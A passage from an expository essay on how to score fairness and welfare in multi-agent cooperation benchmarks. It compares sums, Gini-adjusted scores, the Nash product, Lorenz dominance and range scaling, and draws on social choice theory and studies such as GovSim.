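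Penalising inequality also has a practical justification. An agent that demands 90% of every surplus may do well against partners that care only about points, but people will often reject its demands and leave it with nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt suppose that some people dislike unequal payoffs. For player i, with monetary payoff $x_i$, the utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

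The weight a measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and b measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than a, since people mind being behind more. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. In the ultimatum game, a player with a = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the total. A player who is behind and has a = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

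A designer could score a team by adding up these utilities, which at first looks quite different from using the Gini coefficient. But suppose all agents have the same a and b. For each pair, the gap between the two payoffs appears twice in the sum: once with weight a, for the agent who is behind, and once with weight b, for the agent who is ahead. If T is the total payoff, the gaps over all pairs add up to nGT, by the definition of G. Therefore

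$$\sum_i U_i = T\left(1 - (a+b)\,\frac{nG}{n-1}\right)$$

So the result is another Gini-adjusted score, and only the sum of a and b affects it. It makes no difference to the score whether agents mind being behind or feel bad about being ahead. The next table gives the teams' scores for several values of a + b:

| Team | a + b = 0 | a + b = 2/3 | a + b = 1 | a + b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 26 | 15 | −1.5 |
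| B | 46 | 32.7 | 26 | 16 |
| C | 37 | 31 | 28 | 23.5 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When a + b = 0, this measure is the sum score. When a + b = 2/3, it is three times the ordinary Gini-adjusted score, and when a + b = 1, it is the AI Economist's equality times productivity. Team A leads until a + b reaches about 0.15, Team B leads from there to 0.8, and Team D leads above 0.8. Team C, which wins on the Nash product, does not lead at any value of a + b.

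The identity also shows that many "envy" metrics measure payoff gaps, and "payoff gap" would be a more accurate label for them. The weight a is often described as an envy parameter, and a benchmark may report the sum of the terms it weights, or just the differences between payoffs, as the amount of envy in a team. These gaps match envy in the fair-division sense if all agents value bundles identically, because an agent that took over another's bundle would then get the other's payoff. If their reward functions differ, the metric can be positive when no agent envies another, as in the concert game, or zero when one does, as in the example with payoffs of 5 and 5.

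### The levelling-down objection

In the last column of the table, team A scores less than team E, although its worst-off member earns three times as much as anyone in E. This is an extreme form of a general problem. Making the rich poorer can reduce inequality even if nobody becomes richer. If team C's two richer members lost points until the payoffs were (7, 7, 7), the payoff gaps would vanish and 1 − G would rise from 0.84 to 1.

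The philosopher Derek Parfit raised what he called the levelling-down objection against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, a disaster that struck only the better-off would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helped nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this impossible to believe.

One reply is that a change can be better in one respect and still worse overall. Someone can value equality and also care about how much people have. The Gini-adjusted score reflects both concerns, and it falls from 10.33 to 7 if team C is brought down to (7, 7, 7). In the formula with a and b, each extra point for the richest agent changes the total by 1 − (a + b). Reducing the richest agent's lead by destroying some of its payoff therefore lowers the score if a + b is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1, and raises it above 1. When a + b is 1.5, for example, cutting the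 payoff of team C's richest member from 16 to 14 raises the score from 23.5 to 24.5. The objection therefore rules out large penalties but not moderate ones.

The philosopher Larry Temkin questioned the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He pointed out that many people think it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if changing this would benefit nobody. Similarly, someone might reasonably think the most productive Clean Up group would be fairer if the agents that relied on the others' cleaning had fewer apples, even if the cleaners got no more. But this view is about exploitation, and a payoff gap alone isn't enough to establish that.

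Fehr and Schmidt's theory suggests a different answer. They exclude b = 1 because a person would then be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead over someone else, which they find very implausible. But a + b can exceed 1 even if b is small, because people who are behind may mind a great deal. If they do, reducing the richest person's lead makes those behind better off, so it is not levelling down. This argument works for people who have such feelings, but not for agents whose rewards depend only on their own points, because the penalty then reflects the designer's preferences rather than the agents'.

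Parfit suggested giving priority to the worse-off without valuing equality as such. On this view, a benefit matters more the less its recipient has, regardless of what others have. The Nash product has this feature when gains are positive, and so do the other averages $M_p$ with p below 1. None of them can rise when somebody loses and nobody gains.

A moderate Gini adjustment can't either, but it differs from Parfit's view because it weights each agent by rank. Suppose two agents can get either (4, 10) or (6, 6), and a third agent gets the same payoff in both cases. If the third agent gets 20, the Gini-adjusted score is higher for (4, 10), at 7.8 against 7.6. If the third agent gets 1, it is higher for (6, 6), at 3.2 against 3.0. The Nash product is higher for (4, 10) whether the third agent gets 20 or 1. A designer who thinks the third agent's payoff shouldn't affect the choice has a reason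 to use the Nash product or another of these averages. One who thinks fairness depends on how everyone's payoffs compare can accept the reversal and use the Gini-adjusted score.

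## The case for reporting several scores

A designer can have equally good reasons for using the Nash product or the Gini-adjusted score, even when the two measures rank teams differently. Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting several scores for each team.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave the best-known argument for doing so. The natural measure of a single learner's performance is the reward it collects, but they claimed that no single number can adequately track a system whose agents have mixed incentives. They proposed four instead:

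- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step, or the sum score divided by the length of the episode.
- Equality is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that strips a resource early gets a low value.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

In the game, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare stays bare until the next episode. Agents can also give each other time-outs by firing a beam that removes the target for 25 steps but doesn't directly reward or punish anyone.

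Early in training, the agents moved at random, and efficiency was high because apples were plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so well that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From around episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, which left fewer harvesters at any one time and let the apples regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

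The first and last stages would score about the same on the sum of payoffs, but their peace scores differ. Someone interested only in payoffs could ignore this difference, because payoffs already reflect the apples that agents lose during time-outs. But it matters when deciding whether to deploy the agents, because a group that conserves its apples by force may behave very differently when only one side can use force. In a second experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam, and it drove the others out of a territory and earned more than they did.

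### Welfare and behaviour

Efficiency and equality describe welfare, since they depend only on the agents' payoffs. Two groups with identical payoffs can still differ in sustainability and peace, which describe behaviour because they depend on what the agents did and when. Later researchers have often kept the welfare metrics and changed the behavioural ones to suit their games.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, repeated the claim about single numbers almost word for word. They kept three of the metrics, and for Clean Up they replaced peace with the amount of waste the agents removed from the river. They also used Harvest, a version of the apple game in which an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents averse to being behind the others preserved the apples by fining anyone who took too many,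 but the fines cancelled much of the benefit. Apple consumption alone would have made these groups look much better off than they were, and total reward alone would have hidden how well they preserved the apples.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, followed the same reasoning when they built GovSim, a benchmark in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which ends fishing for good.

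| GovSim metric | Definition | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months before the resource collapses, up to 12 | Behaviour |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | Behaviour |
| Total gain | An agent's catch over the whole run | Welfare |
| Efficiency | The group's catch as a share of 600 tons (12 months at 50) | Welfare |
| Equality | 1 − G | Welfare |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable limit | Behaviour |

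Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, all since superseded. These are some of their averages over the three settings:

| Model | Survival time | Survival rate | Gain per agent | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 53% | 66.0 | 94% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 47% | 58.5 | 91% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.6 | 40% | 62.4 | 94% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 | 0% | 20.0 | 91% | 36% |
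| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0% | 20.0 | 57% | 20% |

GPT-4o had the best average on every metric, so it ranks first whichever one is used. The other models are harder to rank. Claude 3 Opus sustained the resource slightly longer than GPT-4 Turbo but collected less, although both differences are well within the margins of error. Claude 3 Haiku destroyed the resource in the first month of every run but still matched Opus on equality. Llama 3 8B destroyed it just as quickly, with slightly less over-usage than Opus.

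Over-usage is a doubtful metric because the published formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five agents took 20 tons each, they would empty the lake, but none would count as over-using it.

Papers from 2026 choose which metrics to take from these lists. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) uses all four of Perolat's metrics. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reduces GovSim's list to survival and total gain. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives one agent power over the rest, adds the share of the remaining pool that this agent takes each round. It also measures over-usage per capita, because the total doesn't show who is responsible.

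Survival and total gain can miss large differences in equality. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes simple learning agents in a version of the GovSim fishery. In one case, the lake survived all 12 months and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, while every agent caught 120 tons under the paper's own method. The two groups would look almost the same on survival and total gain, but equality was only 0.70 in the first group and 1 in the second.

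Behavioural metrics also need more interpretation than their names suggest. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes peace as a measure of how far agents' policies exhibit defection, yet in Perolat's game the agents shot each other more as they got better at preserving the apples. A high sustainability score can also mean very little. In Gathering, a game where apples reappear on a fixed timer and agents cannot deplete them, Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that a simple learning algorithm had the highest sustainability of any method, at 508, but only about a sixth of the best method's efficiency. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a value near 500 only means that the agents collected apples at a steady rate, however slow. Stripping an orchard in the last few steps would even raise the metric, because the agents would collect those apples late.

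The metrics can still be useful for diagnosis. Gallego had language models write programs to control ten agents and revise them three times. In some runs the models saw only the mean reward after each attempt, and in others they also saw Perolat's four metrics. In Clean Up, the extra information raised the average efficiency of the final programs by 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gallego's explanation is that the same poor total can result from too few cleaners, which stops the apples growing and lowers sustainability, or from too many, which lowers equality because the cleaners give up reward while others eat. The percentages are rough, since each setting had only three independent runs and the ranges overlapped. But the explanation fits the results for Gathering, where there is no such ambiguity and the extra metrics made little difference.

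### When the agents disagree about welfare

A single score can also be unfair to agents that pursue a different welfare function from the benchmark's. In the concert game, Bach has the higher sum, with payoffs of (4, 1), and Stravinsky has the higher minimum, with (2, 2). A benchmark that used only the sum would mark down a pair that reliably went to Stravinsky together, even though they cooperated perfectly by another reasonable standard.

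The problem arises only because the game is asymmetric. If the concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, and Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function would recommend it.

They studied agents trained separately on different welfare functions. In one method, each agent has a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that it switches to when it detects defection. They trained these agents on the sum and on the sum minus a penalty for gaps between the players' recent rewards, but not on the minimum or the Nash product.

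One of their games is played on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. Always doing so gives the highest total payoff, but one player benefits more than the other. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, it is therefore better for the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a "disagreement coin" alone.

Independently trained agents that both maximised the sum scored 0.82 out of 1 in this game. When the agent in the first role maximised the sum and its partner used the inequality penalty, the score fell to 0.12. Swapping the welfare functions raised it to 0.92, so using different functions did not always lower the score. When it did, this was partly because agents mistook their partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

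Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept a set of welfare functions and switch when they notice that their partner is following a different one. Pairing the sum-maximiser with such a partner raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. However, flexible agents are exploitable, because an agent that accepts both functions will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

These scores come from a measure that Stastny and colleagues designed to avoid favouring one welfare function. Let $F$ be a set of welfare functions, $x$ the agents' joint way of playing and $d$ a failure to cooperate. For each function $f$ in the set, let $f^{*}$ be the highest value that any way of playing could reach. The normalised score is

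$$\max_{f \in F} \; \frac{f(x) - f(d)}{f^{*} - f(d)}$$

Each fraction measures how much of the possible improvement the agents achieved according to one function, and the normalised score is the largest fraction. In the concert game, suppose the set contains the sum and the minimum, and failure means going to separate concerts, for payoffs of (0, 0). Bach gets 5/5 on the sum and 1/2 on the minimum, while Stravinsky gets 4/5 and 2/2, so both score 1. A fair coin toss between the concerts has expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which give 0.9 on the sum and 0.75 on the minimum, so it scores 0.9, below both of the outcomes it mixes. Adding the Nash product, which the coin toss maximises, would raise its score to 1, so the ranking depends on which functions somebody decides to include.

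If the set contains the sum, the minimum, the Nash product and the Gini-adjusted score, and the five teams are the available outcomes, then teams A, B, C and D all score 1 and E scores 0.1. So the measure is good at detecting a failure to cooperate, but it can't rank successful teams that do well on different functions, and agents could exploit it by aiming for whichever function is easiest.

### Ranking without choosing

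Some comparisons don't require a choice of welfare function. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher, because the better-off player gets 11 instead of 15 and the worse-off player gets 1 instead of 10.

Generalised Lorenz dominance extends this idea. The economist Anthony Shorrocks developed it in 1983 to compare income distributions. It compares running totals of each team's payoffs, added from the poorest agent up. One team dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

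| Team | Poorest agent | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 2 | 24 | 46 |
| C | 7 | 21 | 37 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first four teams all dominate E, but none of them dominates another, because in any pair of the four, each team is ahead in at least one column.

If one team dominates another, a welfare function scores it at least as high as the other, provided the function is impartial and never falls after a Pareto improvement or an order-preserving transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one. The sum, the minimum and the Gini-adjusted score meet these conditions, as does the Nash product when disagreement points are equal and gains are positive. Leximin also ranks the dominant team at least as high. Payoff gaps and 1 − G may not, because a Pareto improvement can make them worse.

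These functions must agree because Pareto improvements and transfers can turn the dominated profile into the dominating one. For example, (6, 13, 18) has running totals of 6, 19 and 37, so team C dominates it. If its richest agent gives one unit to the poorest agent and one to the middle agent, the payoffs become C's (7, 14, 16). Neither transfer can lower the value of any function in the class.

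When the running totals cross, some functions in the class will rank the teams differently, because each running total is itself in the class. Team B has the higher combined payoff for its two poorest agents, but team A has the higher combined payoff for all three.

Dominance settles some comparisons between real groups of agents. In the *Kant-Q* fishery, every agent in the equal group caught 120 tons. The other group's mean was 113, and its poorest agents can't have averaged more than that, however many of them one counts, so the equal group dominates. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on Harvest. Selfish agents had the highest equality, at 0.99, compared with 0.96 for agents that cared about each other's rewards and about fairness. With only two agents, both payoffs can be calculated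 from the total and the equality metric. The selfish pair earned about 243 and 247 points per episode, and the other pair earned about 346 and 374. Every function in the class therefore ranks the second pair higher, although the equality metric ranks the selfish pair first.

Dominance leaves many of the more interesting comparisons unresolved. In the Clean Up experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, the even group has a lower total than the productive group, but its poorest agent scores higher. Dominance also ignores the size of the differences, so a team with a slightly lower total cannot dominate another even if its poorest members are far better off. And it assumes that a point is worth the same to every agent.

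### Leaderboards and hidden weights

A leaderboard normally has to put one entry first, because listing A, B, C and D as joint winners wouldn't help a user who has to pick one. An automated search also needs to rank its options. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite the prompts and code that a second language model used to write programs for playing Clean Up. The agent kept a change only if the score rose, and it could not have made that decision from four metrics that moved in different directions.

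Gallego fixed one objective in advance for each experiment, either efficiency or the minimum, and reported the other metrics as well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, optimising the minimum gave an efficiency of 3.16 and an equality of 0.98, compared with 3.20 and 0.55 when efficiency was the objective. The worst-off of the ten agents earned 290 points when the minimum was the objective. Protecting that agent reduced the total by only about 1%, which could not have been seen from either objective alone. This result may not hold for agents with separate interests, because a single program controlled all ten and could schedule turns at cleaning.

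Another objection is that readers will combine the scores anyway, using unstated weights. If they count how many GovSim metrics a model wins, they count survival twice, as survival time and survival rate, but equality only once. Stating the weights lets readers criticise them. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, rescale five GovSim metrics and combine them into one score. Survival time, survival rate and low over-usage each have a weight of 2/8, while gain and equality each have 1/8, so three quarters of the score describes behaviour. They say they wanted to emphasise sustainability.

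Because the formula is public, anyone can easily check what these weights imply. If 120 tons per agent counts as the maximum gain, the unequal fishing group from *Kant-Q* would score about 92 out of 100, losing less than 4 points for inequality. The same check reveals a serious flaw. Five agents who emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each would still score about 42, nearly all of it for equality and the supposed absence of over-usage.

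An explicit formula may still not measure what it was meant to measure. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) rejects total resources as a measure partly because a total doesn't penalise groups in which one agent does all the work. The paper instead uses a score that adds weighted terms for productivity and survival and subtracts a weighted term for conflict, but none of these terms directly measures how the agents divide the work.

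Reporting many metrics also lets authors emphasise the one on which their method does best. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and chance alone decides which does better on each of four independent metrics. The new method has a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, of winning on at least one. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers this figure, but authors still have several chances to find a favourable result.

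Readers often struggle to tell why a paper puts one metric first. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) judges agents in Harvest by sustainability alone in the main text and reports all four metrics in an appendix. The experiments changed the size of the rewards during training, which was a reason for this choice, but the appendix avoids the problem by using the original rewards. The choice didn't obviously favour the paper's own method either, because a rival did slightly better on sustainability when the rewards stayed fixed. If the researchers had named a main metric before running the experiments, readers wouldn't need to guess why they chose it.

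Authors can also publish the payoff profiles so that readers can calculate any welfare function. Efficiency and equality scores alone don't let readers do this when there are more than two agents. Team B's payoffs of (2, 22, 22) have the same total and Gini coefficient as (8, 10, 28), but their minimum is 2 rather than 8, and their Nash product is 968 rather than 2,240.

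## Whether different agents' payoffs can be compared

Readers can calculate any score from published payoff profiles, but most scores make sense only if a point is worth the same in every role. If a designer chose each role's point values arbitrarily, team A's total of 48 is also arbitrary.

A score that never compared one agent with another would avoid this problem, but no reasonable score can do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the relevant theorem, which Sen proved in 1970 by extending a famous result of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose each agent's unit and zero are arbitrary, so that rescaling or shifting one agent's payoffs must not change the ranking of outcomes. Suppose also that the ranking is impartial, depends only on the payoffs in the two outcomes under comparison, and puts one outcome above another if every agent does better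 in it. Two agents are enough to produce a contradiction:

1. Take the outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 2), which the agents rank in opposite ways. Rescaling and shifting can turn the first agent's 3 and 1 into any two numbers in the same order, and likewise for the second agent's 1 and 2. The ranking must therefore settle every conflict between the two agents in the same way.
2. An impartial ranking can't always side with the same agent, so every conflict must be a tie.
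3. Then (3, 1) ties with (1, 2), which ties with (4, 1.5). That makes (3, 1) and (4, 1.5) equally good, although both agents do better in the second.

(Arrow and Sen assumed less than impartiality. They required only that no single agent's preferences always decide the ranking.)

Sen's solution was to ask which changes to the payoffs only relabel them, and to require the ranking to stay the same under those changes but not necessarily under others. A score depends more on comparing agents when fewer changes leave its ranking the same.

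### What each score needs

| Score | Changes that never affect its ranking | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number; adding a different constant for each agent | A common unit, but no common zero | The constants add the same amount to every team's total |
| Minimum, leximin | Applying one increasing function to all payoffs | Comparable levels | Only the order of the payoffs matters |
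| Gini-adjusted score | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number; adding one constant to all of them | Comparable levels and a common unit | Levels determine who is poorest, and units determine what a gain is worth |
| Summed payoff gaps | The same as for the Gini-adjusted score | Comparable levels and a common unit | A gap is the difference between two agents' levels |
| Nash product | Multiplying each agent's gains by its own positive number | A meaningful zero for each agent, but no common unit | Every team's product changes by the same factor |
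| Other averages $M_p$ (finite p, not 0 or 1) | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number | A common unit and a common, meaningful zero | The weight on an agent's gain depends on its distance from zero |
| Envy-freeness | Applying a different increasing function to each agent's valuations | Only each agent's own preferences | Each agent compares bundles by its own valuation |

These differences largely explain why the sum and leximin disagree. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) consider rules that satisfy a strong Pareto principle, treat agents impartially, and rank any two outcomes using only the payoffs in those two. If agents have a common unit but each agent's zero is arbitrary, the sum is the only such rule. If only payoff levels can be compared, leximin is the only such rule that also ignores agents with no stake in a choice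 and doesn't always favour the best-off. The sum meets those two extra requirements as well, so the two rules differ only in which comparisons they use.

If every agent's zero is arbitrary, we can't tell which agent is worst off, so a score can't give that agent priority. Trading off one agent's gain against another's loss requires knowing which is larger, which we can't know if only levels are comparable. Leximin seems to require less comparability because it needs no common unit, but d'Aspremont and Gevers suspected that it doesn't really require less once an observer can compare people's welfare at all.

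According to a theorem that Robert Deschamps and Gevers published in 1978, if an observer can compare both levels and units, the same conditions allow only leximin and the sum, though ties in the total can be broken in different ways. The conditions exclude the Gini-adjusted score because an agent with no stake in a choice can reverse the score's ranking, as when a third agent's fixed payoff decided between (4, 10) and (6, 6).

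The Nash product avoids the contradiction above because each agent's zero is not arbitrary. If payoffs can be rescaled but not shifted, the first agent's 3 and 1 can't become any two numbers in that order, because their ratio is always three. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) describes a theorem for the case where all payoffs are positive and each agent's payoffs have a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit. Some rules then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. Under further technical restrictions, all of these rules raise each payoff to a positive power and multiply the results together. An impartial rule has to use the same power for everyone, which gives the Nash product. Kevin Roberts, and Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, derived the product in related ways around 1980. Kaneko and Nakamura measured everyone's gains from an outcome that is among the worst for all.

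### Rescaling one role

The five teams show how much the choice of units can matter. Suppose the designer changes how the benchmark counts points in the third role, and all the agents behave exactly as before. This table gives the winner on each score:

| Score | Original | Role 3 divided by 10 | Role 3 multiplied by 10 | 6 added to role 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | B | A |
| Minimum | D | B | D | D |
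| Gini-adjusted | B | A | B | A |
| Smallest gaps | D and E | E | E | D and E |
| Nash product | C | C | C | C if the disagreement point also rises by 6, otherwise A |

Dividing role 3's payoffs by 10 turns team D into (10, 10, 1) and team B into (2, 22, 2.2). D's minimum drops from 10 to 1 while B's stays at 2, so B now ranks first on the minimum. On the Gini-adjusted score, team A now leads with 7.2, and B falls from first place to fourth with 4.3. Multiplying role 3's payoffs by 10 instead gives B a total of 244, compared with 75 for A.

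Much smaller changes are sometimes enough to alter a ranking. If role 3's payoffs were 11% higher, B would beat A on the sum. If they were a little over 30% lower, C would beat D on the minimum. Subtracting 5 points from every payoff in role 3 would also put C first on the minimum, with 7 points to D's 5, but wouldn't change the ranking by the sum.

Arbitrary units also weaken the test of impartiality, because swapping two agents' payoffs assumes that both are on the same scale. In the game from Stastny and colleagues, no impartial welfare function ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10). But if the second player's unit were a twentieth as large, the same outcomes would be (1, 220) and (15, 200). The first would then have the higher sum, 221 to 215, though the second would still have the higher Nash product.

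But a smaller number can also reflect a real difference in payoff. Role 3's payoffs could be a tenth as large because the designer counts apples in tens, or because agents in that role really eat a tenth as many apples. The Nash product gives the same ranking in both cases. The philosopher Nebel has developed a framework that can distinguish them, because it replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for. If the role really has become ten times poorer, a designer may well want the ranking to give it more weight, as the minimum does.

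### What a reward number means

Which scores are appropriate therefore depends on what the rewards represent. There are at least four possibilities.

In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), the numbers in a profile can be an observer's own evaluations of how well each person is doing, rather than anyone's utilities. The observer makes these evaluations comparable before applying any rule, and others may disagree with them. A benchmark designer can likewise declare that one point counts equally in every role. All the scores are then meaningful, but they depend on that declaration, so the designer should consider it carefully. Designers often choose reward sizes for unrelated reasons. In *Fairness over Equality*, which describes agents with unequal rewards, Demir and colleagues chose the sizes to make the inequality visible without destabilising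 training. That is sensible for an experiment, but it doesn't show that a point is worth the same to each agent.

A reward may also be a count of some resource, such as apples, dollars or tons of fish. This reading supports comparisons best, because nine apples are more than three and the count has a natural zero. All the scores in the table of winners are then meaningful as statements about resources, but not necessarily about benefit. Sen objected to measuring people's advantages by their goods because some people, through disability for example, can do less with the same goods. The same problem arises in a benchmark when one robot needs twice as much electricity as another to do the same job.

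If each agent works for a person, its reward may stand in for that person's interests. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which each human principal delegates to one agent. They prove that agents can have exactly the same preferences as their principals and achieve the highest possible total for themselves, yet fail to achieve the highest total for the principals. For example, suppose the agents can choose between payoffs of (6, 0) and (0, 4), which are worth (6, 0) and (0, 8) to their principals. The second agent and its principal have the same preferences, because doubling every payoff doesn't change any choice. But if the agents maximize their own total, they choose the first option, which gives the principals a total of 6 when they could have had 8.

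Maximising the agents' total payoff is guaranteed to maximise the principals' total only if the same factor converts every agent's payoff scale into its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars, both with payoffs from 0 to 6. One passenger's payoffs also run from 0 to 6, but the other's run only from 2 to 4, so adding up the cars' payoffs would exaggerate how much the second passenger has at stake. On this reading, comparing agents is therefore justified only if somebody has first compared the principals.

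Finally, a reward may represent an agent's own preferences, inferred from its choices. This gives the weakest support for comparing payoffs between agents, because choices between gambles don't determine a zero or a unit. Sourbut and colleagues add that wellbeing may be absent or unknown in artificial agents, so it can't supply a common scale either. Envy-freeness is still meaningful, and so is the Nash product if there is a good reason for each disagreement point.

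Researchers sometimes derive a unit from how consistently people choose, but this unit can be misleading. Zhong and colleagues, who infer several groups' rewards from pairwise choices, use a standard formula in which the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference in reward. The formula gives a difference of 1 if a group picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, and 2.9 if it does so 95% of the time. A group with more consistent choices therefore gets more weight in a sum, whether it cares more or just read the responses more carefully.

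In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the option with the highest sum depends on how each group's rewards are scaled. Two groups want opposite things, and a compromise is available. Each group gets 1 from its own favourite, 1/2 from the compromise and 0 from the other group's favourite. All three options have a sum of 1, but the compromise has the highest minimum and the highest Nash product. If the second group's rewards were twice as large, its favourite would have the highest sum, at 2 compared with 1.5 for the compromise. The compromise would still have the highest minimum and Nash product.

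### Scaling each agent to its own range

A common repair is to rescale each agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1:

$$s_i = \frac{v_i - v_i^{\min}}{v_i^{\max} - v_i^{\min}}$$

Adding up the rescaled payoffs gives a rule called relative utilitarianism. If the five teams are the available outcomes, role 1's payoffs run from 1 to 36, and those of roles 2 and 3 run from 1 to 22. Team B scores highest with 2.03, followed by C with 1.50, A with 1.48, D with 1.11 and E with 0. Multiplying role 3's payoffs by 10 or adding a constant to them doesn't change these scores, because role 3's minimum and maximum change in the same way.

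This rule avoids the contradiction at the start of the section because its ranking of two outcomes depends both on their own payoffs and on each role's highest and lowest payoffs, which may come from other outcomes. Arrow objected that adding an option everybody considers the worst can therefore change which option ranks first. For example, suppose a sixth team has payoffs of (0, −50, −50), the lowest in every role. The ranges of roles 2 and 3 grow from 21 points to 72, while role 1's range grows only from 35 to 36. Each point in roles 2 and 3 now counts for much less, and the winner changes to team A, which scores 2.56 to B's 2.06.

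As d'Aspremont and Gevers note, this objection loses its force if there is a fixed worst imaginable outcome for everyone. A benchmark designer should therefore take each role's highest and lowest payoffs from the rules of the game, not from test results. Even then, a role's highest payoff may come from exploiting everyone else, which is an odd standard for a cooperation benchmark. CoopEval's reference points, universal defection and universal cooperation, are more relevant.

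Better reference points don't remove the comparison between agents. When Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatized relative utilitarianism in 1999, they presented it as proof that social choice doesn't require such comparisons. Baccelli disagrees. Changing an agent's unit and zero doesn't change the ratio between any two of its payoff differences, so these ratios can be compared between agents. Relative utilitarianism does compare them. With the original five teams, it counts a gain of 35 points in role 1 as equal to a gain of 21 points in role 3. The Nash product also compares agents, since doubling one agent's gain cancels out halving another's. Both rules replace the exchange rate in the raw points with a different one.

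Range scaling needs an argument that its exchange rate between agents' payoffs is better than the original one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that people's favourite options can differ greatly in cost. Range scaling counts somebody content with cheap food as no better off than somebody content only with caviar, provided both get what they want. In a benchmark, it would give equal weight to an agent whose payoff can vary between 0 and 100 and one whose payoff can vary only between 9 and 10.

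Ranks are another way to avoid units. The Borda count, originally a voting method, gives a team one point in each role for every other team that does worse in that role. Team B gets 9 points, C 8, D 7, A 6 and E none. These points stay the same under any change to a role's payoffs that preserves their order, but they ignore how large the differences are. d'Aspremont and Gevers give an example in which three selfish people divide a cake. The first gets less than a third, and the other two share the rest equally. Giving the first person even less always scores higher under the Borda count, because two people gain and only one loses.

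### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Demir and colleagues used range scaling to train agents in asymmetric social dilemmas, where agents that behave identically can earn different amounts. In *Fairness over Equality*, they adapted two games:

- In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Normally each coin is worth 1 point, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. In the unequal version, one agent gets 0.5 per coin and the other gets 1.5, and their losses are 1 and 3.
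- In Harvest, the apple game with time-out beams, five of the ten agents get 0.5 per apple and the other five get 1.5.

They tested two existing methods for making agents care about fairness. Inequity aversion applies Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for earning less or more than the others. Social value orientation penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target, which was equality in these experiments. Both methods compare running totals of reward in which older rewards count for progressively less.

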